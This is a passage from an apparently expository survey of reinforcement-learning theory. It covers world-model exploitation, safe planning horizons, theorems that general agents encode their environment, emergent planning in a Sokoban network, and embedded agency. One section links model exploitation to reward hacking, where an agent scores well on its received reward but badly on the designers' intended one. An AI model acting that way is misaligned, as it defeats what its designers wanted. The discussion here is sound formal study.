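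Restricting the agent to near-optimal policies doesn't prevent reversals, since the theorem also covers the set of all such policies. With p = 0.8, a robot that takes the road and sits down one time in fifty earns 0.794. A robot that takes the bridge one time in ten and otherwise completes the road earns 0.801. The model with p = 0.5 correctly values the first policy at 0.794 but values the second at 0.774, so it ranks the first higher.

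But that mistake reduces value by only 0.007. The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but not how much the two policies differ in value or whether a planner would ever choose the worse one. The model with p = 0.5 is exploitable in this sense, yet a robot that plans optimally in it behaves optimally in the environment.

### The link with reward hacking

The definition of model exploitation follows the one Joar Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent does well on the reward it receives and badly on the one its designers intended. They compared two reward functions in one environment, whereas model exploitation involves two sets of dynamics and one reward function. The theorem about open subsets covers both cases.

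Any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by keeping the true dynamics and constructing a second reward function that rewards whatever the overrated policy does more often than the better one. The reverse isn't always possible. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing a red button and another rewards pressing a green one. Switching between them reverses the ranking of always pressing red and always pressing green. No error in the dynamics could reverse that ranking, because the reward doesn't depend on the state.

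The two problems also differ when the agent has only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, there is always an imperfect reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair, for instance by treating some of them as ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that these conditions don't guarantee an imperfect world model with this property. In its counterexample, one policy always earns the maximum, another always earns nothing, and the third falls in between whatever the dynamics. Every model therefore ranks the three policies correctly, so the missing guarantee poses no danger in this case.

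### A safe horizon

Since small reversals are nearly inevitable, the paper also defines a version that ignores them. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the environment prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. For that to happen, the model's errors about the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. Lobel and Parr's bound limits each error, so it also limits the horizon at which such a pair can exist. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model is not ε-exploitable as long as

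1/(1 − γ) ≤ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to a quarter of that, 0.0025, extends the horizon to 21 steps. A simpler and stricter rule keeps the horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives limits of 10 and 20 steps.

Because of the square root, greater accuracy extends the safe horizon only slowly, partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the possible total reward grows. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10 per cent of the highest possible value, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0025 extends the safe horizon from about 12 steps to about 45.

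The formula is exact for the worst case, but other cases can be much milder. The paper compares the bound with the actual reversals in a small environment with three states and γ = 0.9. One model had an error of 0.81 and a bound of 8.79, and its largest reversal was 0.66. Another had a smaller error, 0.64, and a smaller bound, 8.52, but its largest reversal was 4.35. Ranking the two models by their bounds would therefore put them in the wrong order.

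An agent can lose more than ε without a reversal, because a pair counts as a reversal only if the model's preference and the true preference both exceed ε. In the example of the two platforms, platform B is better by only about 0.004 in the model but really worse by 1.5, so the pair would not count as a reversal with a tolerance of 0.01. Within the safe horizon, the planner's loss can be as high as 2ε by the doubled simulation lemma.

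### Is the planner or the model at fault?

When an agent with a world model does badly, its designers have to decide what to fix. Zhu and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. The planner's part is the loss that would remain if the same planner used the true dynamics. The model's part is the additional loss from planning with the model instead.

The model's part of the loss can be negative, because one mistake can cancel another. The robot whose critic undervalued the halfway point took a bridge with p = 0.6 and lost 0.27. If its model had wrongly predicted p = 0.4, the robot would have valued the bridge at 0.36 and the road at 0.45, and it would have taken the road, which was the better route.

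Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, the designers cannot work out the two parts by watching the agent, even if they know the planner and the model exactly and can watch for as long as they like. In a two-step example, the planner looks only one step ahead and leaves home only if the model predicts a gain from doing so. The model predicts that going out never earns anything, so the agent stays at home and earns nothing.

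- In one possible world, the first step outside earns 1. The planner would have found this reward with the true dynamics, so the whole loss is due to the model.
- In another possible world, the first step earns nothing and the second earns 1. The planner would have missed this reward even with the true dynamics, so the whole loss is due to the planner.

The robot never goes out, so the designers see the same thing in both worlds. The model's predictions about staying at home are perfectly accurate. No method can use these observations to tell the two extreme cases apart better than chance. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a total loss of c, any method of estimating the planner's part from such observations has an average error of at least c/2 in some possible world. Always guessing c/2 achieves this bound.

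The result applies only to passive observation. If the designers make the robot go out for two steps, they learn which world it is in.

### Acting on a predicted gain only when it exceeds the error

An agent can avoid harm without settling who is at fault. Zhu and colleagues consider an agent that already has a reference policy and is thinking of replacing it with one that looks better in the model. They prove that

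true gain ≥ predicted gain − error bound for the new policy − error bound for the old policy

so the change is safe whenever the right-hand side is positive. The two error bounds come from the same sum of one-step errors as the simulation lemma, but they are often much smaller than the lemma's. They count only errors in the states that each policy really visits, and multiply each by the range of values the model predicts there. Zhu and colleagues add up rewards without discounting over a fixed number of steps, but the argument also works with a discount factor.

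Suppose the robot normally takes the road, whose dynamics it knows, and its model predicts p = 0.95 for the bridge. The predicted gain from switching to the bridge is 0.855 − 0.81 = 0.045. An error of x in the bridge's probability changes the bridge's value by 0.9x, so the switch is safe if the robot knows that its estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. If the estimate could be off by 0.15, as it was for the bridge with p = 0.8, the robot should stay on the road.

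That kind of certainty takes a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, the robot needs about 740 crossings to be 95 per cent confident that an observed success rate is within 0.05 of the true one. Zhu and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, whatever the method, so the robot needs four times as many crossings for half the gain.

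An agent that replans at every step may not finish the plan it evaluated, so this case needs a further argument. Zhu and colleagues apply the test separately in each state. The agent considers taking a new action once and then returning to the reference policy, and it takes that action only if the predicted gain exceeds the error bounds for both actions. They prove that the resulting policy is no worse than the reference policy overall, even if the agent departs from it many times. This holds because the total difference in value between the two policies is the sum of the true gains at the states where the agent departs, and each of these gains is positive.

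In long tasks, a crude bound on the error makes this test almost impossible to pass. Suppose the agent knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that δ is at most 0.01. A new action must then have a predicted gain of more than 0.9 when ten steps remain, and more than 99, out of a possible 100, when 100 steps remain. To approve a new action in such a long task, the agent needs tighter bounds for the particular states and actions involved.

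Failing the test doesn't mean a change is harmful. If the bridge holds with probability 0.99 but the robot has seen few crossings, the robot will reject an improvement. Zhu and colleagues therefore check promising changes further when they fail the test, a procedure that also improved the tool-using language models they tested. In practice, the error bounds are estimates too. One version sets them from past comparisons in which the designers measured the model's error. It limits the probability of approving a harmful change only if future comparisons resemble the past ones.

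### Does adding a model ever make a policy worse?

Deng and colleagues claim more generally that adding a "reasonably accurate" world model to any existing policy gives a combined policy that is no worse, and strictly better when simulation identifies an improvement. For the proof they refer to a manuscript in preparation, "Critiques of agents". A month later, *Critique of Agent Model* (Xing, Deng and Hou, 2026) proposed a design for agents that includes a separately trained world model. This paper has the same three authors and nearly the same title as the manuscript, so it is probably the same work, but its abstract mentions neither the theorem nor a definition of "reasonably accurate".

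Without such a definition, the claim can fail. If "reasonably accurate" means a model error below some fixed positive level, the bridge is a counterexample for any level. If p is slightly below 0.9 and the model's prediction is slightly above 0.9, a robot that used to take the road will switch to the bridge and do worse. Its loss is tiny, but on the two platforms an error of at most one percentage point led to a loss of 1.5 out of 10, and a robot already on platform A would have done better without the model.

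A weaker version of the claim does hold for any model. By the simulation lemma, if the combined policy scores at least as high as the old one in the model, it can be worse in the environment by at most twice the bound on the value error. For a short task and a small δ, "no worse" is nearly right. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the loss could be as large as 99.5 out of 100 under the same guarantee.

The claim is also true if "reasonably accurate" means that the predicted gain exceeds the error bounds, as in Zhu and colleagues' theorem. Accuracy then depends on the decision as well as the model. Suppose the robot's estimate of p = 0.95 could be wrong by 0.06. The bridge's value could then be wrong by 0.054, which is more than the predicted gain of 0.045 from leaving the road, so the model doesn't justify the switch. But a robot whose old policy was to sit down halfway and earn nothing could safely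 use the same model to switch to the bridge.

The agent that Deng and colleagues built uses a learned component, the configurator, instead of a test of this kind to decide when to plan. They train the whole agent with a reward that depends mainly on whether its final answers are correct. This training can teach the agent to skip simulation where it tends to mislead, but only on tasks similar to those it was trained on.

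## Proofs that capable agents encode their environment

An agent without a world model cannot be misled by errors in one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that "the world is its own best model", and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and reacting alone. A robot that tests every plank before putting its weight on it does not need to estimate p. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues accept that later systems have largely supported Brooks's view, since model-free agents now handle a wide range of tasks.

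But an agent without a separate predictor can still hold information about its environment in its policy. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that Brooks was attacking representations that engineers design by hand. Brooks's argument doesn't settle whether successful agents rely on implicit ones.

### The good regulator theorem

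In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, but their theorem is weaker than the title suggests. According to Richens and colleagues, the paper showed, under several strong assumptions, that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpreted this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state.

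However, a deterministic policy can assign the same action to every state. For example, a robot that takes the road in any weather has a deterministic policy, but nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching it.

Another family of results, including a well-known theorem by Leonard Savage, also falls short. These results show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Those beliefs only have to fit the agent's choices, so they can be wrong about the world. For example, a robot that consistently treats a weak bridge as a strong one can satisfy the axioms.

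### Goals built from sub-goals

Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent does well at many goals in its real environment. They prove that anyone who can question the agent about its choices could work out the environment's true dynamics.

The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The robot's world meets the last condition if somebody pulls the robot out whenever it falls in the river, so that it can always go back to the start. The agent receives a goal as input instead of a reward function, and its policy specifies one action for each combination of goal and history.

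The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, called sub-goals, and its depth (D) is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault.

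The theorem allows for imperfect agents. An agent's failure rate (λ) limits how far its chance of achieving a goal may fall below the best possible chance. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with λ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.54. The theorem assumes that this bound holds for every goal up to depth D, although the proof uses only a small number of them.

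### How the agent's choices reveal a probability

To find out what the robot's policy implies about the bridge, an observer gives it an either-or goal:

- cross the bridge N times and arrive on at most k of those attempts, or
- cross the bridge N times and arrive on more than k of them.

The two options must begin with different actions, so the robot's first action shows which option it has chosen. The observer then repeats the question with a larger k.

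Suppose that the bridge holds with probability 0.8 and N is 10. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | More than k |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | More than k |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | At most k |

A perfect robot switches to the first option at k = 8, so the observer estimates p as 8/10. The switch shows that p is between about 0.74 and 0.84. An imperfect robot with a failure rate below 0.39 must make the same choices, because in every row of the table the worse option has at most 61 per cent of the better option's chance.

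The robot can always return to the start and the goal has no deadline, so the robot's chance of success, and therefore these choices, depend only on p. By asking the same kind of question about every state, action and outcome, the observer can reconstruct the whole table of transition probabilities. The observer needs only the agent's answers, and the method works the same way for any agent and environment that meet the assumptions.

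### The error bound

Over N attempts, the number of successes has an average of Np and a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). Whenever the agent chooses an option, that option is at least 1 − λ times as likely to succeed as the other. A substantial share of the probability therefore lies on each side of the switching point. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much can lie far from the average, so the switch must come within 1/√(1 − λ) standard deviations of it.

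Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one to return and try the bridge and one for the outcome, and the first action adds one more. The depth is therefore 2N + 1, or 21 for ten attempts. In terms of depth, the error in the estimate of p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((D − 1)(1 − λ)) )

The table gives the bound for a transition with probability 0.5.

| Failure rate λ | Depth 51 (25 attempts) | Depth 5,001 (2,500 attempts) |
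|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.032 |

Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must encode an accurate model if it maintains that performance on very deep goals. Richens and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for when λ is small and the depth is large.

Rare events are an exception. If a transition has probability 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is 0.006, six times the probability. Such an agent may treat the event as impossible, which matters if the event is the bridge collapsing.

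### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that none exists for agents whose goals all concern the next step. If the robot is asked to be at the goal one step from now, it should take the bridge whenever p is above 0, since the road takes two steps. If it is asked to be in the river one step from now, it should take the bridge whenever p is below 1. It can do both tasks perfectly without revealing anything else about p.

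The general proof uses environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, so a perfect short-sighted policy doesn't constrain the probability of any outcome. An agent that looks one step ahead only needs to know which action is best for each target, and it can know this without knowing the probabilities.

### An extraction experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience.

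They used a simpler kind of either-or goal, which offers a run of successes or a run of failures. On a bridge with p = 0.8, the chance is 0.21 for seven successes in a row, 0.20 for one failure, and 0.17 for eight successes in a row. A perfect robot therefore prefers seven successes to one failure, but one failure to eight successes. These two choices alone place p between 0.797 and 0.812.

The table shows the average error in the extracted probabilities.

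| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped at first, then made little difference. After 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agent's own knowledge.

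Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption for any failure rate below 1. The extraction still worked, and the average error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth an agent could handle with a low average failure rate. This suggests the worst-case assumption is stricter than it needs to be.

However, these agents already had an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but it can't show that a model-free agent has one.

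### How much one goal reveals

A policy for a single goal carries much less information, and Harwood and colleagues calculate how much. In their setup, the environment has n states and m actions, and an observer starts by giving equal weight to every possible table of transition probabilities. The observer then learns which policy is optimal for some reward function. The reward must depend only on the state and cannot be the same in every state, and the policy must be deterministic and have no memory.

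They prove that the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information, in three steps:

1. Count the policies. With m choices in each of n states, there are mⁿ.
2. Show that ties are negligible. Two policies can have exactly the same value, but only in a vanishingly small share of environments, so almost every environment has a single optimal policy.
3. Show that each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. For any two policies, take an environment where the first is optimal and, wherever they choose different actions, swap the effects of those actions. The second policy is now optimal. The swap matches each environment with another one, so neither policy can have a larger share.

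Learning the optimal policy therefore cuts the set of possible environments to 1/mⁿ of its original size. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) policies, so the observer gains 20 bits, or two bits for each state's choice among four actions.

The full transition table for such an environment has 360 free numbers, because each of the 40 state-action pairs has ten outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. A single policy can supply at most 20 bits, so an observer would need the optimal policies for at least 18 different reward functions to gain even one bit about each number.

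The amount depends on what the observer already believes, but not on the discount factor or the agent's reward function. Suppose the observer knows everything about the robot's world except p, and considers every p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The observer then learns from "take the bridge" that p is above 0.9, and from "take the road" that it is below. On average the observer gains 0.47 bits, less than the 1 bit the formula gives for one choice between two actions. Harwood and colleagues prove that n log₂ m is the upper limit whatever the observer's initial beliefs. Their results don't cover policies that are good but not optimal, or policies that use memory or chance.

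The gap between 20 bits and a full model comes from the number of goals. Suppose the robot chooses optimally for every discount factor, not only 0.9. The bridge is better when p > γ, so if the robot takes the bridge at γ = 0.75 and the road at γ = 0.85, p must lie between 0.75 and 0.85. Each new goal splits the range of possible values at another point, and Richens and colleagues' either-or goals let the observer choose that point. Harwood and colleagues consider such goals unnatural and regard rewards as the more usual way to describe an agent's purpose.

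### Randomised agents and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed a deterministic policy and left open what happens when the agent can't see the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

A randomised agent can hedge by tossing a fair coin for every either-or goal. It then always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, but an observer learns nothing from its choices. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below one half. An agent within this limit has to favour the better option whenever the difference is large enough, so the observer looks for the point where its preference changes.

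The guarantee is a little weaker. For p = 0.5 and 2,500 attempts, the error is at most 0.012 for a perfect agent and 0.020 for one with a failure rate of 0.4. Cifuentes also proves that the simpler goals, with one run of successes and one run of failures, are enough for a deterministic agent. The original proof needs goals that list a huge number of acceptable sequences.

The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually try the bridge N times, and each attempt succeeds with probability p whether or not the robot notices. The robot's only real decision is its initial choice between "at most k" and "more than k", and it needs information about p to choose correctly.

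This works because the goals refer to the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that the theorem fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. When everything looks the same, all behaviour produces the same observations, so the agent needs no model to achieve such goals. A penalty for taking a long time, which most real tasks have, might also make the result false, since random wandering would no longer be optimal.

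### Knowing some parts of the environment

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if a deterministic policy without memory is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough to make the policy exceed it. A small weakness can be enough, since an agent that is 1 per cent less likely than an optimal one to achieve each of 500 sub-goals has less than 1 per cent of the optimal agent's chance of achieving them all.

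This makes a single failure rate for all goals a poor description of a real agent, though it doesn't refute the earlier theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. Lu and colleagues examine one transition at a time, using goals whose chance of success depends only on that transition. An agent can then pass the test for the bridge even if it fails for the rest of the map. Their approach departs less from earlier work than they suggest, because Richens and colleagues' proof already uses only the either-or goals for the transition in question.

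With a failure rate λ below one half and N repetitions, they bound the error for a transition that passes by

1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2λ)) + λp(1 − p)/(1 − 2λ)

For p = 0.5, a perfect agent and 25 repetitions, this is 0.019, compared with 0.1 in the original theorem. But with λ = 0.1, the second term stays at 0.031 regardless of the number of repetitions, while the original bound keeps shrinking. The new bound is therefore better for short goals but worse for very long ones.

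The test also needs the true probability as an input, because a transition passes only if that probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. Examiners can therefore use the test to confirm that an agent knows something they already know, but not to learn anything new about the environment.

### What an agent must remember

All these theorems assume a fixed environment, and an agent that must cope with changes to its environment may need to know more. Richens and colleagues compare their result with a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to many such changes must have learned what causes what. Suppose high water and wet planks usually occur together. In an unchanging environment, an agent only needs to know how often each combination of the two follows each action. If someone might cover the planks, the agent also needs to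 know whether the water makes them wet.

Agents usually have to find out about such changes for themselves. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that could be in any of several environments and isn't told which. They show that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each when it reaches that state.

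The strong bridge and the weak one are such a pair. If the robot's memory at the start is the same in both cases, it must behave the same way in both. Its best option is then to take the bridge one time in three, which loses 0.03 compared with the optimal policy whichever bridge it faces. To do better in both cases, it must start with some information about the bridge in its memory, for instance from an earlier crossing. In general, the theorem applies when the agent's loss is less than half the product of the probability of reaching the decision, the discount by that time, and the difference in value between right and wrong actions.

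An agent can remember which bridge it faces without having a model of that bridge, so Yamin and colleagues prove a second theorem. If an agent's memory is good enough to predict the values of a rich set of one-step test goals, then one can decode the local transition probabilities from it. The result follows mostly from this assumption. The value of a one-step test is an average over next states, so a memory that predicts enough of these values already contains the probabilities in another form.

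They tested both ideas with small neural networks in a grid world. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the cases, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying one. An agent that always commits to one arm would succeed half the time.

After training, they tried to predict from each network's internal state whether the controls were swapped and which cell the agent would reach next from the fork. The last column gives the error rate of always guessing the most common next cell.

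| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy on swapped controls, after a return to the fork | Error on next cell | Error of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Remembers the last three steps | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and its own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

On the first visit to the fork, no network's internal state predicted the controls better than chance, because the corridor gives no evidence about them. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, the internal states of the networks with memory distinguished the two control settings almost perfectly. The network without memory did worse than blindly committing to one arm. The correct action at the same position was opposite in different episodes, so its training signals conflicted and it often failed to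 commit to either arm.

The evidence for a decodable model is weaker. Memory reduced the prediction error, but errors of 17 to 33 per cent are large for a world with deterministic moves. The most successful agent with memory had the least decodable dynamics of the three. In this experiment, an agent could succeed just by knowing which case it faced.

### Encoding a model without using it

The main objection to all these theorems is that they show what information a policy contains, not what the agent does with it. A printed sheet could list the best route for every discount factor. A reader could work out p from the sheet, but the sheet doesn't simulate anything. Richens and colleagues state this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent plans with it.

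The proof uses only about N goals for each transition, and a sheet of modest size could hold the answers to those. A sheet for every possible goal would be impossibly long. Ten attempts at the bridge have 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, and a goal can accept any set of these, which already makes 2¹⁰²⁴ goals. An agent that handled all of them would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate, but this argument goes beyond the proof.

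The objection also limits what the theorems imply about Brooks's advice to avoid hand-made representations. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, since any agent that can handle a wide range of long tasks must have learned how its environment behaves. Learning to be general is then at least as hard as learning the environment's dynamics. But this doesn't mean that engineers have to build a world model into the agent. Model-free training might produce the necessary information without anyone planning for it, and Brooks's advice could still be sound.

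Questioning an agent can also miss knowledge it has. An agent with an accurate model but a bad planner may choose so poorly that its answers reveal little. To find out whether an agent has a model and uses it, researchers have to look at its internal workings.

### Planning inside a model-free network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network learned through 250 million steps of model-free training. It processes each position three times before it moves, and earlier work had found that it plays better with extra time to compute.

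They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. This definition doesn't require a separate world model. They looked for each part of this process in turn.

1. They asked whether the network represents its future moves. For each square of the board, they trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's activations whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another probe predicted from which side the agent would next enter the square.
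2. They decoded these predictions over the whole board and watched them change as the network computed.
3. They altered the activations that represent a plan, to see whether the agent's behaviour would change accordingly.

The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. The comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle itself and appear to find a plan that the network doesn't have. Each of the main probes had only 160 adjustable numbers and used the activations for a single square, so it could do little of the solving itself.

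The decoded predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. It extended several paths at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much like bidirectional search. When Bush and colleagues changed the representation of a plan, they could make the agent form and carry out a different one. This is the strongest evidence, because a probe alone could pick up information that the network stores but doesn't use.

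The examples of plan revision are qualitative, and the study covers one network in one deterministic game. The network's internal layout also matches the grid of the board, which makes plans of this kind easier to represent and to find. The probes decode what the agent expects to do and where the boxes will go as a result. They don't recover a model of what would happen after every possible action, which is the kind of model Richens and colleagues' theorem is about. A network trained for one kind of goal doesn't need such a complete model.

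A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), looked for the mechanism behind the plans in the same family of networks. It traced how the activations change over time and analysed the network's convolutional kernels, small sets of weights that the network applies identically at every square. Like Bush and colleagues, it concluded that model-free training had produced a network that plans.

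## When the environment contains the agent

The Sokoban network doesn't have to plan for anything that might happen to it, because nothing on the board can affect the computer that runs it. The definition of an optimal policy assumes the same separation. In the formula for a trajectory's probability, the agent can change its own factors without changing the environment's. But a real robot beside a river is part of its environment. Water can damage its controller, another robot may run the same program, and somebody could cover the sensor that supplies its reward.

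In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects it only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is playing real life, and the environment she is trying to improve contains her. AIXI is a good theory of how Alexei works, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody has an equally good theory for Emmy. Her situation causes problems for the definition in at least three places.

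| Fact about the agent | Step it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of its environment | Comparing all policies and taking the best | The robot's choice of route is a fact about the world that the robot might predict |
| It is smaller than its environment | Giving some weight to the true environment | No complete description of the river fits in the robot's memory |
| Its environment can alter it | Treating the policy π as a fixed rule | A fall into the river changes how the controller works |

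Treating the agent as separate from its environment is still a good approximation for the robot's single trip, because the robot's calculations don't affect the bridge. The approximation is worse for an agent that can predict its own behaviour, meets copies of itself, or can reach the source of its reward.

### Actions the agent will never take

To find the best policy, an agent needs the value of every option, including those it will reject. An outside observer can find these values by imagining a different agent in the same environment. An agent that reasons about itself as part of the environment may already know what it will do. To value the other options, it then has to work out what would happen if something it knows were false.

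Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so the usual formula for its expected payment given that it takes the $10 divides by zero.

An agent that relies on logical proofs can do even worse. Suppose it knows its own program, searches for a proof that the $5 is the better choice, and takes the $10 only if it finds none. Let X be the statement "taking the $5 pays $5, and taking the $10 pays nothing".

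1. If the agent proves X, it takes the $5.
2. "The agent takes the $10" is then false. In logic, a false condition implies anything, including that the agent gets nothing, so X is true.
3. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that a proof of X would make X true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove that much can also prove X itself.
5. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

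Further thought doesn't correct the mistake, and the agent never takes the $10, so it never sees what reward it would have received for doing so. The dogmatic prior kept an agent on a bad policy in the same way.

If the agent were slightly uncertain about its own behaviour, it would give every action a positive probability, but it could still draw the wrong conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Damaged agents do badly, so it expects turning right to end badly and always turns left. People take the $10 without trouble, so a workable method presumably exists, but nobody has yet made it into a general theory.

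### What a small agent can compute

No program can compute AIXI's choices, so AIXI can't be part of any world it considers, since those worlds are all programs. A function is limit computable if some program's successive guesses converge on the right answer, even if the program never signals that they have. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, AIXI doesn't meet even this weaker standard, but a version that may fall short of the best value by a small amount ε does.

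The tolerance helps when two options are tied. If the bridge and the road have exactly the same value, increasingly accurate estimates can favour first one and then the other forever. A robot that switches only when the difference is large enough will eventually stop switching. Even then, it can't tell when its guess is final, so it doesn't know when to set off. Approximations that run on real computers have further limitations. Di Franco's planner, for instance, considers only small recurrent networks, and the true environment may not be among them.

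The big world hypothesis, put forward by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton in 2024, holds that the world is always bigger than the agent, even if the agent gets a bigger computer. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) explain that if this is true, an agent may have no room for the optimal policy, and should then keep adapting an approximate one to its current surroundings. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, add that the agent must be careful about what it takes in, keeps and discards.

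Suppose a robot works at a thousand bridges in turn, spending a thousand days at each, and then returns to the first. Half the bridges are strong (p = 0.95) and half are weak (p = 0.8), and the robot has room in memory for a note about only one bridge. With a fixed policy, it can do little better than take the road everywhere, for a value of 0.81. If it overwrites the note at each new bridge, it can come close to 0.83, the average of 0.855 for crossing the strong bridges and 0.81 for taking the road at the weak ones. A robot with room for a thousand notes could learn about every bridge once and then stop learning.

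Researchers usually study such agents by limiting their memory, computation or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues instead make the agent part of the environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so a finite pattern of cells can act as an agent. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent, whatever its size, faces a partially observable environment with infinitely many states.

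They also conclude that any agent that stops learning is suboptimal, but this depends on the objective they chose. Their agents seek "interactivity", which is high when future behaviour is complex yet predictable from past experience. This objective itself favours continued learning. A robot that is rewarded only for crossing one unchanging bridge can stop learning once it knows that p is above 0.9, even if the world around it is infinite. Limited capacity reduces reward only when the agent can't hold the information it needs for good decisions.

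### The best program for a given machine

If no feasible agent can follow the optimal policy, the definition sets a standard that every real agent fails. In the 1990s Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different one, bounded optimality, which compares programs instead of policies:

l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(M running l, in μ)

Here M is the machine and L_M is the set of programs it can run. The environment keeps changing while the machine computes, so a program's value already reflects any loss from slow computation. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best.

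Suppose the bridge is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the robot can find out which by analysing a set of drawings. Going straight to the road is worth 0.81. Choosing with full knowledge is worth 0.8325 on average, but if the analysis takes one step, discounting reduces this to 0.75, so the bounded-optimal program goes straight to the road. On a machine ten times as fast, analysing the drawings first is worth 0.82, so a program that does this is better. The two programs are equally good when the analysis takes about a quarter of a step.

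The exact best program is hard to identify and may change with every small change to the hardware. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine.

Bounded optimality accounts for the agent's size but not its ignorance, because μ is still in the formula. To say which program is best, someone has to know the environment or average over possible environments, and finding that program may take far more computation than M can provide. In practice the designer does this, and the designer is outside the problem, like Alexei.

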